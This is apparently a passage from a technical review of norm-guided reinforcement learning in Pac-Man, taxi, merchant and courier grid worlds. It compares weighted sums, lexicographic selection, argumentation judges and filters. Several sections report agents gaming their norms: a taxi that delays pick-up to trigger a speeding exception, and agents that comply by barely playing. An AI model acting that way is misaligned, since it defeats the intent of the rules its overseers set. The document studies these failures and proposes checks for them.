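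The ranking has no effect in the second case, because the norms don't conflict once the game forces the merchant to move towards the market. The earlier penalties for the same norms, picked by hand through trial and error, were 5 and 120. If the map and rewards are the same, those penalties were about three quarters higher than necessary.

The ban on danger needs a weight of 57.5 in one case and only 2.9 in the other, probably because of the duty to unload. A merchant that may fight keeps its goods and profits from the second area, so only a large penalty keeps it out. A merchant that has to give up its goods there gains little by entering. The weight a norm needs therefore depends on which other norms are in force, and may need to change when they do.

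All three are single trained agents on small maps, and they behaved as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the weights have the calculated effect, but it doesn't show whether the same weights would work on another map, and the toy example suggests that often they would not.

### Adding a permission by retraining

Neufeld tested a changed norm in miniature Pac-Man. Under the duty to be benevolent, an agent trained for 9,000 games on violation flags ate 0.142 ghosts per game. Neufeld then added one norm, a permission to eat the blue ghost, and retrained the agent. It ate 0.851 ghosts per game, its win rate fell from 82.0% to 68.5%, and its average score rose from 433.74 to 441.71 points.

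The new figures are identical to those of an ordinary agent that never had any norms, as they should be. The permission overrides the ban, so SPINdle no longer proves any move forbidden, every flag is 0, and the agent chooses by task value alone. The match confirms that the supervisor handles the permission correctly, but it is a weak test of learning.

This change of norms required new training, unlike an edit to a filter's rules. An agent that has learned its norms from the supervisor's flags stores them all in one table, so nobody can remove one norm separately.

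### Switching a learned norm on or off

Ordered bolts have a table for each norm, so the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0 and restore it by putting the weight back. In the third merchant experiment, the permission took effect after the first 15 steps.

A permission in this system is a bonus that cancels a penalty, so it has to be suspended along with the ban it applies to. If someone suspended the ban on cutting wood but left the permission active, the merchant would earn a bonus of 88.1 for felling a tree when it had no wood. The automaton of a suspended norm also has to keep running. Otherwise, when the market deadline came back into force, there would be no record that the merchant had already left home.

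The more serious limit is that the tables all predict what will happen if the agent continues with the policy it was trained on. Changing a weight changes how the agent compares these predictions, but not the predictions themselves.

The courier robot from the previous section shows the effect. It can turn right for a 5-point parcel or left into a yard with a 1-point parcel and a forbidden 10-point one. Suppose it has trained with a high weight on the ban and has used the same next action to update all its tables. Turning left then has a task value of 1.

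If somebody now lifts the ban, the best plan is to turn left and collect 10 points, but the robot still compares 1 with 5 and turns right. If it were already in the yard, it would take the newly permitted parcel, because that choice depends only on the immediate reward. Switching a norm off therefore works poorly when the change calls for a different route. It works well for single decisions, such as whether to cut the tree in front of the merchant, and the published experiment tested this easier kind of change.

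The policy improvement theorem guarantees that an agent that switches to new, fixed weights, using correct tables, does at least as well on the new weighted total as it would by continuing with its old policy. The courier earns 5 points either way. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the total is the best possible or that the remaining norms keep their ranking. A weight that was high enough before the change may now be too low. If the designer dropped the pacifist's duty to unload and retrained the agent with a weight of 2.9 on danger, it would probably fight its way through both areas.

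Neufeld and colleagues note that a change may require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the computationally demanding first part of the calculation. New weights would correct the ranking, but the tables would still predict the old behaviour. The designer would have to train the agent further to get the best policy under the new norms. A norm that was not used in training has no table, so changing the weights cannot put it into effect.

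### Letting stakeholders argue about exceptions

So far a single designer has written all the norms and exceptions. Alcaraz lets several parties argue about them in π-NoCCHIO, an architecture presented in the 2026 dissertation and named after Pinocchio (π is the usual symbol for a policy). It replaces the theorem prover with a judge made up of "avatars", each a model of one stakeholder's views, such as those of a taxi company or the police. After each move, the judge examines the state that the agent has reached and goes through these steps for every norm:

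1. It turns the state into facts, such as "stopped" and "on the road".
2. Each avatar uses the facts to put forward arguments for setting the norm aside, or for rejecting someone else's argument.
3. The judge merges these into one graph that shows which argument attacks which.
4. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes.
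5. If the norm is still standing and the agent hasn't complied with it, the judge returns −1.

Suppose a norm forbids stopping on a city road, and a taxi has stopped there. The company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers. The police avatar replies that a nearby car park has free spaces. No argument attacks this reply, so it defeats the exception, the norm applies again and the taxi gets a penalty. The fourth step took 6 milliseconds on average on a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

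When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If the ranking doesn't settle the dispute, the judge sets the norm aside and the agent receives no penalty.

The agent learns a task value and a violation value and chooses actions lexicographically, with violations first. The violation reward is the sum of the judge's verdicts, so it counts violations rather than just marking whether any occurred. Stakeholders can dispute whether a norm applies, but in this version all applicable norms have equal weight. Alcaraz suggests splitting the signal by norm and ranking the parts, but does not test this.

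π-NoCCHIO also has its own way to change norms. A human operator can attach a label to each norm: "on" enforces it whatever the avatars think, "off" suspends it, and "none" leaves the decision to them. The labels are part of the agent's state, and during training they change at random. The agent therefore learns separate values for each setting. A courier trained in this way would know that turning left is worth 10 points when the ban is off, which the ordered bolt's switch can't provide. But with three labels per norm, n norms multiply the number of states by up to 3ⁿ. Alcaraz also warns that an attacker could tamper with the labels, and suggests leaving the most sensitive norms without any. As with the other trained agents, a completely new norm requires new training.

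### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10-by-10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. A taxi moves slowly or fast in one of four directions. It loses 1 point per step, or half a point if it goes fast, and earns 100 for delivering a passenger. One passenger is waiting on the road and the other at a parking spot. The taxi loses an extra 5 points for using the parking spot. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. The last two norms have exceptions. Training took 2 million steps and about ten minutes on a laptop.

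| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic game | 77 points out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | No time cost before pick-up; 50 points for picking up a passenger | 140.5 points, the maximum |
| Taxi-C | A 10% chance that the operator enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The taxi obeyed the operator |
| Taxi-D | A shortcut across one pavement tile | The strict agent stayed off it; an agent with a tolerance took it |

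In the basic game, the taxi's state didn't show exactly when morning would turn into day, so the taxi took one step back before picking up its passenger and missed 2 points. The Taxi-C result is based on Alcaraz's observation of the taxi's path and covers only an operator turning a norm on, not off.

The taxi reached the maximum score in Taxi-B partly by waiting. A taxi that has a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed. Waiting carried no penalty until pick-up, so the taxi put off collecting its passenger until evening and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which the agent never breaks the norm but brings about the exception to it. Alcaraz compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. The merchant with the 15-step permission could hardly have learned this strategy unless its state included the step number.

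The simplest remedy in the dissertation adds another table between those for violations and task reward. It records cases in which the agent helps create an exception to a norm and then fails to do what the norm requires. The agent counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. According to Alcaraz, this is enough for basic cases, but cases in which a fully compliant route to the goal is still available require more elaborate versions, which need information about which states are goals.

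The agent that took the pavement shortcut used δ-lexicographic selection. This is Schiehl's rule with a tolerance of δ on the violation value and none on the task value. In Alcaraz's example, the agent has three options:

| Action | Violation value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under strict selection, the agent chooses a. With δ = 0.3, it keeps both a and c, then chooses c, accepting a small risk of a violation for 5 more points.

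In Taxi-D, the tolerance δ was 1, which Alcaraz describes as allowing one violation. But the tolerance applies at every step, so the taxi avoided further violations only because the map had just one useful shortcut.

Alcaraz also proposes a tolerance that adapts to the state, for example 10% of the gap between the best and worst violation values. In the table above, the gap is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, so the agent chooses a again. But one very bad option makes the agent more lenient about all the others. If a fourth action would break ten norms, the tolerance rises to 1, and the agent chooses b.

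## Training beyond small lookup tables

Most of the norm-trained agents so far kept their values in a table, but the full Pac-Man maze has too many states for that. Each of the maze's 97 food pellets has either been eaten or not, which gives 2^97 (about 10^29) arrangements of food, even before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. The miniature maze has only 2,048 arrangements of food. An agent fills in a table entry only by visiting that state, and the entry doesn't help in another state that differs by just one distant pellet.

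The usual remedy is function approximation, in which the agent computes every value from a limited set of learned numbers. In the linear form,

Q(s, a) = θ₁ f₁(s, a) + θ₂ f₂(s, a) + … + θₙ fₙ(s, a)

each f measures one feature of the situation, such as the distance to an object, and each θ is a learned coefficient. A neural network has many more coefficients and works out its own features. Either way, correcting the value of one action also shifts the values of similar actions elsewhere. The agent can then cope with states it has never seen, but its errors spread too.

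### Strict priority with noisy estimates

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction and no ghost is scared. North leads to food and has a task value of 300, while east leads to an empty corridor and has a task value of 120. Neither move leads to a violation, so both have an exact norm value of 0, and a lookup table initialized to 0 would keep them at 0. A network, however, might estimate −0.012 for north and −0.009 for east. Under strict lexicographic selection, Pac-Man would then go east, losing 180 points of task value because of a 0.003 difference in estimation error. In a weighted sum with a weight of 1,000 on the norm value, the same error changes the comparison by only 3 points, so Pac-Man goes north.

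*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) explains why such errors matter more when there are several objectives. With one objective, an agent that picks the wrong action because of a small error loses little, since the two actions have nearly the same value. But when one objective has a threshold, a small error can completely change the outcome on the other. In the paper's test problem, a spaceship must make a two-leg trip as fast as possible while succeeding at least 88% of the time. One policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, and another succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5. If the agent overestimates the second policy's chance of success by three percentage points, it will choose that policy. The study used lookup tables, so all the noise came from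 chance in the environment, whereas a network would also add errors of its own.

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how little network error is tolerable when the agent learns values clipped at a fixed threshold. With a threshold of −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, underestimating a safe next state by more than about 0.005 distorts the value of the current one. With a threshold of 0, any underestimate does. (Neufeld uses a threshold of 0 but clips values only when choosing an action, so this distortion doesn't arise there.) Li and Czarnecki instead let the network learn unclipped values and kept every action within a set distance of the best one, which is the same idea as Schiehl's tolerance. Their simulated car learned to yield and change lanes, so lexicographic selection can work with a network.

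The tolerance has to be larger than the network's errors but smaller than the difference that a real violation makes, which can be tiny. A move that raises the chance of one violation by 5 percentage points lowers the norm value by only 0.05. If the network's errors are around 0.1, no tolerance can meet both conditions. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related criticism, that the value-based method of Skalse and colleagues requires very small tolerances.

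Skalse and colleagues also have a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of comparing norm values state by state. It maximizes the task reward while keeping the policy's total on the norm objective close to the best total reached so far. A multiplier on the norm objective grows when the total falls too far below that best and shrinks otherwise, so the agent in effect trains on a weighted sum of the two objectives, with the weight adjusted automatically. This may be why their policy-based agents earned the most reward in the grid world where their deep Q-network earned none. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also adjust the policy directly in *LPPG-RL*. They object that existing lexicographic methods either need thresholds tuned with prior knowledge or work only in discrete domains.

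### Linear features in the full maze

In 2022 Neufeld tried norm-guided learning with linear features in the full maze. Over 300 games, the agent learned separate linear functions for task value and norm value, and it then played 1,000 test games. Pac-Man had to be benevolent, which ruled out eating either ghost.

With lexicographic selection and a threshold of 0, Pac-Man stayed where it started. Neufeld attributes this to the strict priority of the norms, since Pac-Man could not violate them in its initial position, but strict priority should not have this effect when the norm values are exact. An exact norm value assumes the most compliant play from then on. Pac-Man can move around without touching a power pellet, in which case the ghosts never become scared and there is nothing to violate. An ordinary step therefore has an exact norm value of 0, the same as standing still, and the task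 value should determine the choice. The linear estimates must have been slightly lower for moving, probably because the features linked movement with later penalties. A threshold slightly below 0 might have made Pac-Man move, but the paper gives no results for one.

The weighted sum worked much better:

| Agent | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
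|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | No | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Weighted sum | No | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| No norms | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0 | 0.021 |

Training on the norms cut the number of ghosts Pac-Man ate from 1.669 to 0.034 per game. The average score fell by 318 points, and the ghosts it no longer ate were worth about 327, so compliance barely affected the rest of the score.

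Neufeld concludes that learning the norms works better than filtering, presumably because a trained agent avoids some of the corridors where two scared ghosts could trap it. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that learning works better is thin. The trained agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games and the filtered one ate 43, a gap that chance could easily produce. An agent that used both methods ate 21, which is a more convincing improvement over filtering alone.

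With the filter alone, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 41 orange ones, although the norms forbid both equally. Perhaps the lesser-evil step counted an extra rule against the blue ghost. The earlier filtering test that forbade the blue ghost twice gave almost the same split.

### A permission that the features hid

Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue ghost. The trained agent took no notice and went on avoiding both:

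| Agent | Ghost feature | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Shared | No | 91.7% | 1,226.41 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| No norms | Shared | Yes | 89.1% | 1,351.20 | 0.831 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Split | No | 94.4% | 1,423.87 | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The fault was in the features rather than the supervisor's verdicts. One feature counted the ghosts within one step of Pac-Man, whatever their colour, so a step towards a blue ghost and a step towards an orange one shared a coefficient and always received the same norm value. If Pac-Man meets both equally often in training and only the orange ghost brings a penalty of −1, the agent's best estimate is about −0.5 for each. A high weight keeps it away from both ghosts, as happened here. With a low enough weight, it would eat both, including the forbidden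 one. More training would not help in either case.

Neufeld replaced the count with two binary features, one for whether a blue ghost is near and one for whether an orange ghost is near. The agent then used the permission and ate 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games. It also ate 20 orange ones, which Neufeld considers unnecessary violations. The filtered agent ate none, even with the shared feature, because the filter uses the state's labels and does not depend on what the agent can represent.

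An engineer who adds a norm must therefore check that the features distinguish all the situations the norm treats differently. Neufeld warns that this manual work could become infeasible in complex cases.

### Schiehl's deep network

A deep Q-network removes the need to choose features by hand. Schiehl's version receives six grids that mark the walls, Pac-Man, the ghosts, the scared ghosts, the food and the power pellets. It outputs a value for each direction under each objective. It learns from random samples of stored moves because consecutive moves are too similar. A slowly changing copy of the network provides the estimates for the next state. These agents cannot choose to stand still.

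After the lexicographic network had done well in the miniature maze, Schiehl trained one for 9,000 games in the full maze, along with a plain network without norms, and tested each over 1,000 games:

| Network | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without norms | 17.1% | 437.33 | 535 | 545 | 1.9 hours |
| With norms | 3.0% | 300.49 | 600 | 588 | 24.5 hours |

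The network with norms put avoiding ghosts above everything else, while the plain network earned 200 points for each ghost it ate. Yet the network with norms ate 1,188 ghosts, 10% more than the plain network's 1,080. The norm signal produced no compliance in this set-up.

The plain network also failed, so lexicographic selection should not be blamed for this. The plain network's training error showed no clear decline, and because it did not master the game within the budget, the experiment could not test whether the norms would have worked. The maze itself is learnable, since an agent with a few well-chosen features won 90.8% of its games after only 300 training games. Schiehl suspects that the network's design and settings were at fault, but had too little computing power to try many alternatives.

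The input may be part of the problem. The six grids show where the ghosts are, but not which way they are heading or how many of the 40 scared steps are left. Two states can therefore give the network identical input even though a step towards a ghost is safe in one and fatal in the other.

Training time mattered. A plain network that trained for 54,000 games won 68.2% of its test games and averaged 1,194.30 points, and further training helped little. Schiehl reports no network with norms trained for that long, which would have taken between five and six days at the pace of the shorter run.

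### The tolerance schedule

Schiehl's deep agent changed its tolerance during training. In game i of N, the tolerance is

τ = τ_start + (τ_end − τ_start) · i / N

The tolerance for the norm value rises from 0.1 to 1, and the tolerance for the task value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The rise is surprising, because a norm tolerance of 1 lets the agent commit a violation even where it could comply fully. Skalse and colleagues instead suggest a tolerance that may shrink over time.

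The schedule may have contributed to the failure in the full maze. Violations increased during training and began to fluctuate widely after about 7,000 games, when the norm tolerance had reached 0.8. But training with the same schedule gave good results in the miniature maze, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

For the agents with tables, Schiehl used a proportional tolerance with σ = 0.001. If the best norm value is −2, an action has to reach at least −2.002 to pass. (The formula printed in the thesis, which lacks the absolute value, would demand −1.998 and reject even the best action.)

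For a network, even the correct formula is a poor choice because it makes the tolerance smallest in the safest states, where the norm values are so close that only noise separates them. If the best estimate is −0.01, a σ of 0.001 gives a tolerance of 0.00001, and a σ of 0.5 gives only 0.005. A constant tolerance, which Schiehl used for the deep agents, at least does not shrink in safe states.

### Unavoidable risk and a weaker ranking

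Better estimates would have let Pac-Man leave its starting position, but they would not help the self-driving car that Neufeld and colleagues described at a conference in Lisbon in July 2026. The car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. When its owner asks to be driven to work, it can make the trip, with a tiny risk of a collision, or stay in the garage, with no risk. Strict ranking keeps it in the garage however small the risk is. The car would stay there even if a lower-ranked norm required it to take an injured person to hospital.

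The ranking that Neufeld and colleagues used for their ordered restraining bolts in 2025 has this flaw, and the method for calculating its weights is far too slow for a maze of this kind. In the newer paper, Neufeld and colleagues search for suitable penalties instead:

1. Pick a penalty for each norm, between 50 and 5,000 points.
2. Train five agents that lose these points whenever a bolt detects a violation.
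3. Let each agent play 1,000 games and record its score and its violations.
4. Rate the result, and use the ratings so far to pick the next penalties.
5. After 100 rounds, keep the penalties with the best rating.

The rating is where the weaker ranking comes in. It is the sum of the following terms:

- the average score divided by the highest possible score
- for each norm, b^k · (1 − average violations / most possible violations)

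Here k is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that a large enough base b reproduces the strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues use a small base, b = 10, so that a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

In the car example, with one norm of rank 1 and at most one collision per trip, staying in the garage scores 0 + b. Driving scores 1 + b(1 − p), where p is the probability of a collision, so it scores higher if p is below 1/b. This solves the problem of the parked car, but with b = 10, driving would still score higher with a collision on almost one trip in ten. A base that suits Pac-Man can be far too small for traffic, so the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

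### Deep restraining bolts in Pac-Man

The test maze is 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score is 1,795 points. The agent receives 83 features of the game and the current state of every automaton. Neufeld and colleagues used two learning algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can change them.

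Besides the vegan and vegetarian norms, they tested a deadline requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This duty outranks the vegan norm, so an agent subject to both should eat exactly one ghost. A contrary-to-duty norm requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

Each row below averages 20 separately trained agents, with 10,000 games per agent, so these results are much stronger evidence than the single runs in the earlier experiments. Training took 2.5 to 20 million steps.

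| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | Forbidden ghosts per game | Missed deadlines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all ghosts counted) | DQN | 84.2% | 1,490 | 3.712 | 0.647 |
| None (all ghosts counted) | PPO | 85.2% | 1,498 | 3.644 | 0.727 |
| Vegan | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | 0.009 | – |
| Vegan | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | 0.005 | – |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | 0.053 | – |
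| Vegetarian | PPO | 87.7% | 963 | 0.024 | – |
| Deadline | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | – | 0.121 |
| Deadline | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | – | 0.056 |
| Deadline, vegan | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 0.093 | 0.406 |
| Deadline, vegan | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 1.032 | 0.036 |
| Deadline, vegetarian | DQN | 89.4% | 1,223 | 0.206 | 0.173 |
| Deadline, vegetarian | PPO | 86.4% | 1,194 | 0.400 | 0.048 |
| Deadline, vegan, stop after eating | DQN | 77.4% | 856 | 0.860 | 0.119 |
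| Deadline, vegan, stop after eating | PPO | 90.0% | 1,030 | 1.099 | 0.033 |

The vegan agents ate fewer than one ghost per 100 games. PPO also handled the conflict well, eating about one ghost per game and rarely missing the deadline. With the contrary-to-duty norm, it failed to stop only about three times in 1,000 games.

The vegetarian PPO agent used its permission to eat blue ghosts much less than the DQN agent did, eating 0.73 per game compared with 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues think the features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart, a milder form of the 2022 problem with linear features.

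The violation figures only partly show how the DQN agent that had to be vegan and also meet the deadline failed. It missed the deadline in about 41% of games, but it ate only 0.093 ghosts per game, so it can have met the deadline in at most 9%. In the remaining games, roughly half of the total, the agent got around both norms by barely playing: Pac-Man ate no ghost and never reached the 100 points at which the deadline fell.

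Which agent rates as the better compromise depends on the base b. For the deadline and the vegetarian norm together, the PPO agent in the table missed 48 deadlines and ate 400 orange ghosts per 1,000 games. A DQN agent with an alternative set of penalties missed 78 deadlines but ate 52 orange ghosts. The PPO agent rates higher with b = 10 (103.8 against 102.6), and the DQN agent rates higher with b = 3 (11.9 against 11.6). Even under the supposedly weak ranking with b = 10, one missed deadline counts as much as 20 orange ghosts.

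The DQN agent did better on both norms with the alternative penalties than with those the search had selected, which shows a weakness in the search. Five agents per round are probably too few to rank penalties reliably, but training more would take a lot of computing time. One agent with the longest training takes about five hours on one processor core, so 100 rounds of five agents already take about 2,500 core-hours.

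Neufeld and colleagues compare their vegan and vegetarian agents with two recent methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which both need a hand-written model of the environment. The bolts did better on the vegan norm, with 0.005 to 0.009 violations per game against 0.06 for OFTEN-DEEPRL and 0.19 for policy fixes. Results on the vegetarian norm were mixed. Compared with OFTEN-DEEPRL, which had 0.03 violations and 1,139 points, PPO was slightly more compliant but scored lower, and DQN scored higher but was less compliant. Neufeld and colleagues do not include a strictly lexicographic agent for comparison, so their argument for the weaker ranking relies on the parked car and the choice of b.

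In another experiment, the DQN agent learned from pictures of the game, with two consecutive frames to show movement. The vegan agent ate 0.0009 ghosts per game. The vegetarian one ate 0.10 orange ghosts, partly because scared ghosts turn very pale and are hard to tell apart. Training failed whenever the deadline was combined with other norms. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the missed chance to eat a ghost, whereas the penalty for eating one is immediate. In these tests, the simulator still gave the automata correct labels. A real robot would have to recognize events itself, and its mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing penalties.

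### Warning signs in training

An agent that stands still commits no violations, so the violation count needs to be read alongside the share of tasks completed. Recording how often each norm came into force also helps. For the deadline in Pac-Man, that means counting the games that reached 100 points. Another easy check is to compare the agent with one that does nothing. If the two comply equally well and complete equally few tasks, the agent has probably learned to comply by avoiding the task.

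A rising violation curve is harder to interpret. In Schiehl's miniature maze, violations peaked after about 2,000 games and then fell to almost nothing, so an early rise is not necessarily a reason to stop training. In the full maze, they were still high and erratic near the end. Random exploration cannot explain that rise, since the agent made fewer random moves as training went on. Longer games might explain it, because an agent that survives longer has more chances to eat a ghost. Plotting violations per step, or per power pellet eaten, would separate the effect of longer games from a greater tendency to violate the norm. Plotting the curve next to the tolerance could also show whether the schedule itself is permitting the violations.

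The easiest way to spot norm values that fail to separate permitted actions from violations is to check a few states where the supervisor's verdict is known. If a scared ghost is directly to the east and a safe path lies to the west, the norm value of moving east should end up about 1 lower than that of moving west. If the gap is no larger than the differences between several trained copies of the network, strict selection is choosing actions based on noise. If the gap stays at exactly 0, as it did for the blue and orange ghosts in 2022, the input probably doesn't contain the distinction, and longer training won't add it. This check can't be used on an agent that learns from a single reward with penalties subtracted, like the one with deep restraining bolts, because it has no separate norm value. Its designer has to judge it by its behaviour.

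## Testing what stays compliant without the supervisor

When a norm-trained agent behaves well under a filter, the filter may be the reason. To find out what the agent has learned, a designer has to switch the filter off. The full test compares an agent trained on the task alone with one trained on the task and the norm signal, each playing with the filter on and with it off. The game, training length and number of test games should stay the same throughout.

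### Four combinations in miniature Pac-Man

Neufeld ran this test in the miniature maze with the duty to be benevolent, which rules out eating the ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task only | On | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
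| Task and norms | Off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task and norms | On | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

With one ghost and one power pellet, Pac-Man eats at most one ghost per game, so the last column is also the share of games with a violation. Training on the norms cut that share by 83%, but the agent still broke its only norm in one game out of seven.

The compliant agent scored almost as many points as the plain agent. It ate about 0.71 fewer ghosts per game, which lowered its score by 142 points, but its win rate was 13.5 percentage points higher. Since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, the extra wins added 135 points per game.

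The plain agent under the filter ate no ghosts but lost more than half its games. The norm-trained agent under the filter won more games and scored more points than any other combination, and it ate one ghost in 1,000 games. Neufeld traced that violation to the power-pellet coincidence.

The last two rows also help explain the 142 ghosts that the norm-trained agent ate on its own. A filter can't prevent a violation in a deadlock or the coincidence at the power pellet. Since nearly all the violations disappeared when Neufeld switched the filter on, nearly all of them must have been ordinary moves towards a scared ghost, made when a permitted move was available.

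### Why two selection rules gave the same figures

Neufeld trained one agent with the weighted sum and another with lexicographic selection. The two agents had identical results in every column, both with the filter on and with it off, and Neufeld concludes that the agents had converged to the same policy.

A large weight should make the weighted sum choose the same moves as lexicographic selection. Suppose moving east has a task value of 300 and a norm value of −0.2, and moving west has a task value of 50 and a norm value of 0. With a weight of 10,000, east scores 300 − 2,000 = −1,700 and west scores 50, so the weighted sum picks west, as lexicographic selection does. If the two norm values are equal, both rules choose by task value. The rules can disagree only when the norm values differ by so little that the weighted difference is smaller than the gap in task value.

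But the ghost moves at random, so even two agents with exactly the same policy should get slightly different averages over 1,000 games. Figures that match to two decimal places almost certainly mean that both runs used the same sequence of random numbers. The permission test, in which both norm-trained agents exactly reproduced the plain agent's figures, is further evidence of this. The agreement is a good check on the program, but it isn't a second, independent result. The table therefore reports results for one plain agent and, in effect, one norm-trained agent.

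### Schiehl's agents without a filter

Schiehl ran more repetitions, training five copies of each agent for 19,000 games in the same maze with the violation count as the norm reward. He then tested each copy over 1,000 games, and used no filter in either training or testing.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per 1,000 games | Lowest and highest copy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
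| Table, task only | 81.8% | 525.70 | 586.2 | 290 and 846 | 3.6 minutes |
| Table, task and norms | 95.5% | 556.00 | 37.4 | 8 and 80 | 16 minutes |
| Deep network, task only | 94.5% | 734.62 | 993.2 | 983 and 1,000 | 40 minutes |
| Deep network, task and norms | 95.0% | 545.49 | 1.2 | 0 and 6 | 7.8 hours |

The plain deep agent ate the ghost in almost every game, while the norm-trained agent ate 6 ghosts in 5,000 games. This is the clearest evidence that a norm signal can produce an agent that complies without a supervisor. One of the five norm-trained copies ate all 6 ghosts. A copy that ate none in 1,000 games could still have a true rate of up to about 3 violations per 1,000, and with only five copies it is hard to estimate how often training will produce one that occasionally breaks the norm.

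Deep agents that were equally compliant differed in skill. One copy won all its games and averaged 597 of a possible 599 points. Another was just as compliant but won only 87.4% of its games.

Schiehl also gives figures after 9,000 training games, for comparison with Neufeld's results. Over 1,000 games, the norm-trained table agent won 82.9% and ate 118 ghosts. That is slightly better than Neufeld's 142 ghosts, but chance could easily explain the difference, especially as the 118 apparently comes from a single copy of the agent. The deep agent won 98.7% and ate no ghosts, so it was already compliant without the extra 10,000 training games that the table agent needed to get down to an average of 37.4 ghosts.

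### A forced choice between two violations

Schiehl also tested whether the agent can pick the lesser violation by itself. Pac-Man starts in the middle of a corridor five cells long, with a blue ghost at the west end, an orange ghost at the east end, and a power pellet next to each. There is no food, so Pac-Man cannot win. One norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent, which rules out eating either ghost. A second, contrary-to-duty norm requires it to eat the orange ghost if it is not benevolent. Eating the orange ghost therefore breaks only the first norm, while eating the blue ghost breaks both.

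If Pac-Man steps east or west, it eats a power pellet, and the nearest ghost walks into Pac-Man on the next step. Pac-Man eats that ghost, earns 200 points and is then caught. If Pac-Man stays still, the ghosts move onto the pellets, and it loses without eating anything.

The norm-trained table agent practised for 9,000 games. When it could choose freely, it stayed put in every test game and gave up the 200 points. When Schiehl allowed it to move only east or west, it went east every time and ate the orange ghost.

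If the agent had learned the compensatory reading, in which eating the orange ghost makes up for the lack of benevolence, it would have taken the points in the first test. It didn't, so it had learned the sub-ideal reading. The second result depends on counting violations, since a yes-or-no flag would have penalized eating either ghost equally.

The test is easy, though. The agent faces one decision, always in the same position, and loses the game whatever it does. The test shows that the learned values preserve the count's ranking of two violations, but not that the agent would recognize a deadlock it had seldom met in training. Schiehl didn't try the test with a deep agent.

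### Differences other than the norms

Schiehl's two table agents differ in their discount factors as well as their norms. The plain agent used 0.8 and the norm-trained agent used 0.99. With a factor of 0.8, the 500 points for winning ten steps from now are worth 54 points, less than the 128 points for a ghost two steps away. With 0.99, the same win is worth 452 points. Some of the plain agent's ghost-eating may therefore come from its heavier discounting of future rewards.

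This also casts doubt on Schiehl's suggestion that the norm-trained table agent won more often because the penalties taught it to keep away from ghosts. The deep agents, which both used a discount factor of 0.99, won almost equally often with and without norms, so the discount factor could account for much of the difference between the table agents.

The deep agents also had no "stop" action, so comparing them with the table agents can't isolate the effect of using a network. A deep agent had to choose a direction even when a table agent could have waited for a ghost to pass. This restriction may have mattered less in the corridor test, where moving against a wall had the same effect as stopping.

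Schiehl's fairest comparison is between the two deep agents, which had the same actions, discount factor and network design, apart from the extra outputs for the norm values. The difference between them, 993 ghosts against about 1, is far too large to be explained by the small sample of five copies.

### Where the remaining violations come from

An agent that stores its values in a table can learn that a move breaks a norm only by making that move, and it has to learn this separately in each state. Until it does, the move keeps its initial norm value of 0, the highest possible, so it looks fully compliant.

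The miniature maze has more states than 9,000 training games can cover. With 2,048 arrangements of food and up to 15 cells each for Pac-Man and the ghost, there are up to 460,800 combinations, not counting whether the ghost is scared. Many can't occur, but if a game lasts 20 moves, training contains only 180,000 moves, and most of those repeat familiar routes. The agent may well not have tried the forbidden move in states it has rarely or never visited.

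Schiehl's test games fit this explanation. In games where the norm-trained table agent ate a ghost, it won only 38% of the time and averaged 151 points. In its other games, it averaged 572 points and, judging by the overall figures, won about 98% of the time. Schiehl suspects that the agent had reached situations it hadn't met often enough in training.

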